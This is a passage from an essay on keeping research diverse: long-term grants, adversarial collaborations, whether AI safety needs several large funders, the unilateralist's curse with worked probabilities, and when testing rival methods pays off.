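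The blog Nintil argues that the effect looks too good to be true. Before their appointments, the HHMI scientists already had, on average, more than twice as many top 1% papers as the comparison group, and a gap that large is hard to adjust for. Azoulay and colleagues reply that HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before, which is hard to explain if HHMI only picked rising stars. But if they published 39% more papers in total, the proportion of such papers hardly changed. This comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different methods, but it makes these papers weaker evidence of risk-taking than the scientists' change of topics.

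HHMI funding is also expensive. Its scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than those with NIH funding, and Azoulay and colleagues don't know whether the programme would work for less exceptional people. HHMI also looked for people who had already published an important paper of their own, and in a young field with one dominant approach, most such people will work on that approach. Long grants can let them change their minds, but the grants won't help researchers from a neglected school unless the funder deliberately chooses some.

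### Asking rivals to design the test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and state in advance what each side expects. This can keep a rival hypothesis alive by giving it a test that supporters of the dominant view have agreed is fair. The agreement also makes the result harder for the losing side to dismiss.

Adversarial collaboration works best when both sides accept the same kind of evidence. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a moderate income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. In 2023, they published a joint reanalysis with Barbara Mellers as a neutral referee. Happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest people, roughly a fifth of the sample, and kept rising with income for the rest.

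A larger project on consciousness was less decisive. Supporters of two theories agreed on experiments involving 256 people and published the results in 2025. One theory predicted a burst of activity towards the front of the brain when an image appeared and again when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing. The other predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, but the researchers didn't find it. Neither side gave up its theory. The project took years, but it identified specific failed predictions, which decades of separate experiments had not done.

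In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and neither group moved much after long discussions. They then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but the answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. A joint test can't settle a dispute if both sides expect the important evidence to come later.

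Narrower disputes in AI safety are better suited to this method. For example, supporters of sparse autoencoders and linear probes could agree on a set of models with hidden faults and see which technique finds more of them. The main drawback would be the time required of senior researchers, who would have to agree on a test before knowing which side it would favour.

### Does AI safety need several large funders?

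In 2026, Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, wrote that he would rather have a second funder as large as Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, than have Coefficient Giving double in size. He considers funding too concentrated when a grantee could not replace its main funder if that funder left, and he thinks this is true of many of Coefficient Giving's grantees.

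In such a field, one grant officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether an organisation survives. Lewars says he has been in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Organisations may drop an idea before they propose it, so a funder can narrow research without rejecting anything. A second funder could support some of the projects that Coefficient Giving narrowly rejects. It would also give grantees another source of funding if the first funder lost its money or reputation, as the FTX Foundation did in 2022.

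Lewars also doubts that any large funder can more than double its grants each year, so new money from AI companies' staff could go unspent if it all went to one funder. He runs an advisory business and a small fund, which he acknowledges gives him a conflict of interest.

He lists several objections to his own proposal. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new funder might hire them away from existing ones, or hire people with the same views and add little diversity. He replies that plenty of capable people work elsewhere, including some of the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. That answer works better for global health than for AI safety, where grantmakers have to judge technical research. New funders would probably also make worse grants at first, and each would need its own staff and systems.

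Two funders might also pay for the same project without realising it. They could avoid this by comparing plans, but then one may follow the other's decision instead of judging the project for itself, as in an information cascade. A reasonable compromise would be for each to write down its own judgement before they talk.

The most serious objection is the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether something happens, even if everyone else thinks it is a bad idea. Suppose that each of n independent funders has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project. The chance that at least one of them does is

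1 − 0.9ⁿ

That is 10% for one funder, 19% for two and 41% for five. With 15 funders, slightly more than the largest number Lewars expects, it would be 79%.

Lewars replies that a few professional funders who share information would be much less exposed to the curse than hundreds, and that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. Sharing information does help, but the calculation shows that even five funders have a problem if they decide separately. The calculation assumes, though, that their errors are independent. Funders who all make the same mistakes would approve the project about 10% of the time, however many there were, but they would also provide no diversity.

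Good projects that look strange benefit from the same arithmetic. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of approving such a project, and still a 10% chance of approving a harmful one. Each project's chance of being funded then depends on how many funders have to agree.

| Who has to approve | Harmful project gets money | Good but unusual project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| A single funder | 10% | 30% |
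| Any one of five | 41% | 83% |
| At least two of five | 8% | 47% |
| At least three of five | 1% | 16% |

Requiring two approvals out of five is safer than relying on a single funder and supports more unusual ideas. Requiring a majority is very safe, but it rejects most of the unusual ideas that the extra funders were supposed to help. Funders could therefore ask for a second opinion only when a project might do serious harm, such as research that could reveal how to make a dangerous pathogen. An unpromising interpretability project would probably do no worse than waste money, so one enthusiastic funder should be enough.

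A single fund can get some of the same benefits by dividing decisions among its judges. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks several recommenders to estimate how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant. A computer program then simulates the recommenders taking turns to allocate money to whatever they value most. SFF designed this system to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes.

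Suppose five judges are rating two projects for a $5 million fund. Four rate project X at 0 and the fifth rates it at 10, while all five rate project Y at 5. If the fund averages the ratings, Y wins by 5 to 2 and might get all the money. If each judge controls $1 million instead, X gets $1 million from the fifth judge. This protects minority opinions but also recreates the unilateralist's curse inside the fund, so someone still needs to check for harmful projects.

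### When does diversity waste effort?

Suppose that an established method succeeds in 50% of projects. A rival succeeds in either 60% or 40%, and researchers think there is a 20% chance that it is the better method. Testing the rival in 100 projects would settle the question, but would produce an average of six fewer successes than using the established method. If the rival is better, switching to it would raise the success rate of later projects by 10 percentage points. With a 20% chance of this, the average gain is 0.02 successes per later project, so the expected gains exceed the expected loss if the field will run more than 300 projects after the test.

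If the evidence has already reduced the rival's chance to 1%, the field would need about 9,800 later projects to make the test worthwhile. If people will use the method only 200 more times before the problem goes away, the test isn't worthwhile even if the rival's chance is 20%. Diversity is therefore most valuable early in a field's life, when the evidence is weak and most of the work is still to come.

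Wu and O'Connor give global warming as a case where more disagreement would do no good, because the evidence that humans are causing it is overwhelming. They add that continued disagreement can help companies that want to delay action, as the tobacco industry did. Continuing to test a treatment can also be unethical once doctors have good reason to think it is worse than the alternative. The review *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* concludes that diversity usually leads groups to better solutions but slows them down. The main exceptions are problems simple enough to solve by trial and error, and groups whose members want different things.

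It is often hard to tell in advance which kind of problem a field has. Wu and O'Connor imagine a drug that is worse than the standard one on its own but works extremely well when combined with another treatment. Researchers who correctly concluded that it was worse and stopped studying it would never discover that the combination works. In such cases, it can be worth continuing to study an approach even after it has lost a fair test. But this reasoning could justify funding almost anything, so a funder needs some specific idea of what the losing approach might later be useful for.

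An urgent decision justifies acting on the best available hypothesis, but not ending research on the others. A company that has to choose safeguards for an AI model next month should use the ones that currently work best, while other researchers continue to test alternatives. American officials could likewise have given provisional advice about dietary fat in 1977 and still paid for the large trial that the NIH had judged too expensive.
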